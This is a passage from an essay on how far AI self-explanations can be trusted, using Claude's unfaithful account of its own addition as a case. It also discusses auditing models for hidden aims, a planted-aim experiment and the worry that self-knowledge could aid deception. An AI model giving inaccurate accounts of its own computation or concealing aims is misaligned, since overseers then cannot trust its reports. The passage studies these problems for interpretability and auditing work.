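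A developer wants to know which sums to check before letting Claude add up receipts without a calculator. The schoolbook account would mislead the developer into expecting mistakes from forgotten carries and concentrating on sums that need one. According to the two-path account, Claude picks the number closest to its estimate that has the right last digit. If the estimate is out by more than 5, the answer will be wrong by 10, whether or not the sum involves a carry. The developer should therefore also check sums without carries, such as 32 + 41, which could come out as 63 or 83.

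An engineer can test this claim by replacing the last digit inside the model. To test how a reader understands the explanation, someone can ask the developer which sums now look risky. A developer who starts making predictions about six-digit sums, or about sums that Claude works through in writing, has read too much into the explanation. The explanation should state that its evidence comes from short sums that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered immediately.

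An auditor might have to decide whether a company can keep Claude's explanations as a record of how Claude reached its figures. This one sum is enough to show that the explanations sometimes don't describe what Claude did. It doesn't show how often this happens, which would be hard to measure because tracing a computation takes expert work and often fails. The auditor should reject the explanations as records. The company could instead have Claude send its sums to a calculator and keep the calculator's log, which would record the calculation that produced each figure.

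The reader test applies to the auditor too. A reader who learns that Claude gave a false account may conclude that it lied, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it intended to deceive. An auditor who calls the account false without adding this would replace one unsupported story about Claude's intentions with another.

### Where the procedure runs out

To use the procedure, researchers need something to check the explanation against. When a model adds numbers, they know the right answer and roughly what an estimate should look like inside the network. But they may not know whether a model has a hidden aim, or which change to the model would reveal it. They can plant an aim in a model and see whether an auditor finds it, as they did with the model that put chocolate into recipes, but an aim that a model developed by itself might look quite different.

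Training doesn't solve this problem. Researchers can teach a model to report on its neurons because they can read the neurons and correct its reports, but they can't correct its reports about an aim they haven't found. Tang and colleagues' models could not even report on a neuron they had not been trained on. Pres and colleagues also warn that their method captures only behavior that appears during training, so it may miss rare behavior. Li and colleagues point out that accurate self-knowledge could even make a model better at deceiving people.

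When a safety team cannot test a suspicion about a model, it can either withhold the suspicion or report it as an unconfirmed hypothesis, as Šekrst and Geld propose. Reporting it seems better, because a team that withholds every untested suspicion will also withhold the true ones. However, the people who receive the report must know what "unconfirmed hypothesis" means.

Often nobody knows who will read an explanation. Jacovi and colleagues note that researchers release explanation tools to the public without knowing how users will interpret the results, and that studying explanations in isolation can't replace studying them in use. A developer can test an explanation on fifty colleagues, but a customer may see it in a screenshot without the label. Repeating the reader test after release would catch some misreadings, but only after the explanation had misled the first users.

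The last difficulty would remain even if the developer could test everything. Suppose 100 people read a simple account of a model, and 72 of them form a correct expectation, 18 form a wrong one and 10 form none. A more detailed account leaves 57 with a correct expectation, 3 with a wrong one and 40 with none. The simple account therefore gives 15 more people a correct expectation and 15 more a wrong one. It is better only if a correct expectation does more good than a wrong one does harm.

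For the pupil, a wrong idea about how Claude adds does almost no harm, so the simple account is clearly better. Someone deciding whether to challenge a refused loan could lose the loan because of a wrong idea, while a person who can't follow the explanation may at least ask for help. But the lender writes the explanation and doesn't suffer that loss. Pres and colleagues had to make a similar choice when they trained rules and behavior together. Training the rules alone produced a simulatability gain of 81 percent, and training the behavior alone let 0.5 percent of harmful requests through. Giving the two equal weight produced a gain of 66 percent and let 3.5 percent through. These results show the tradeoff, but not which setting a developer should choose.
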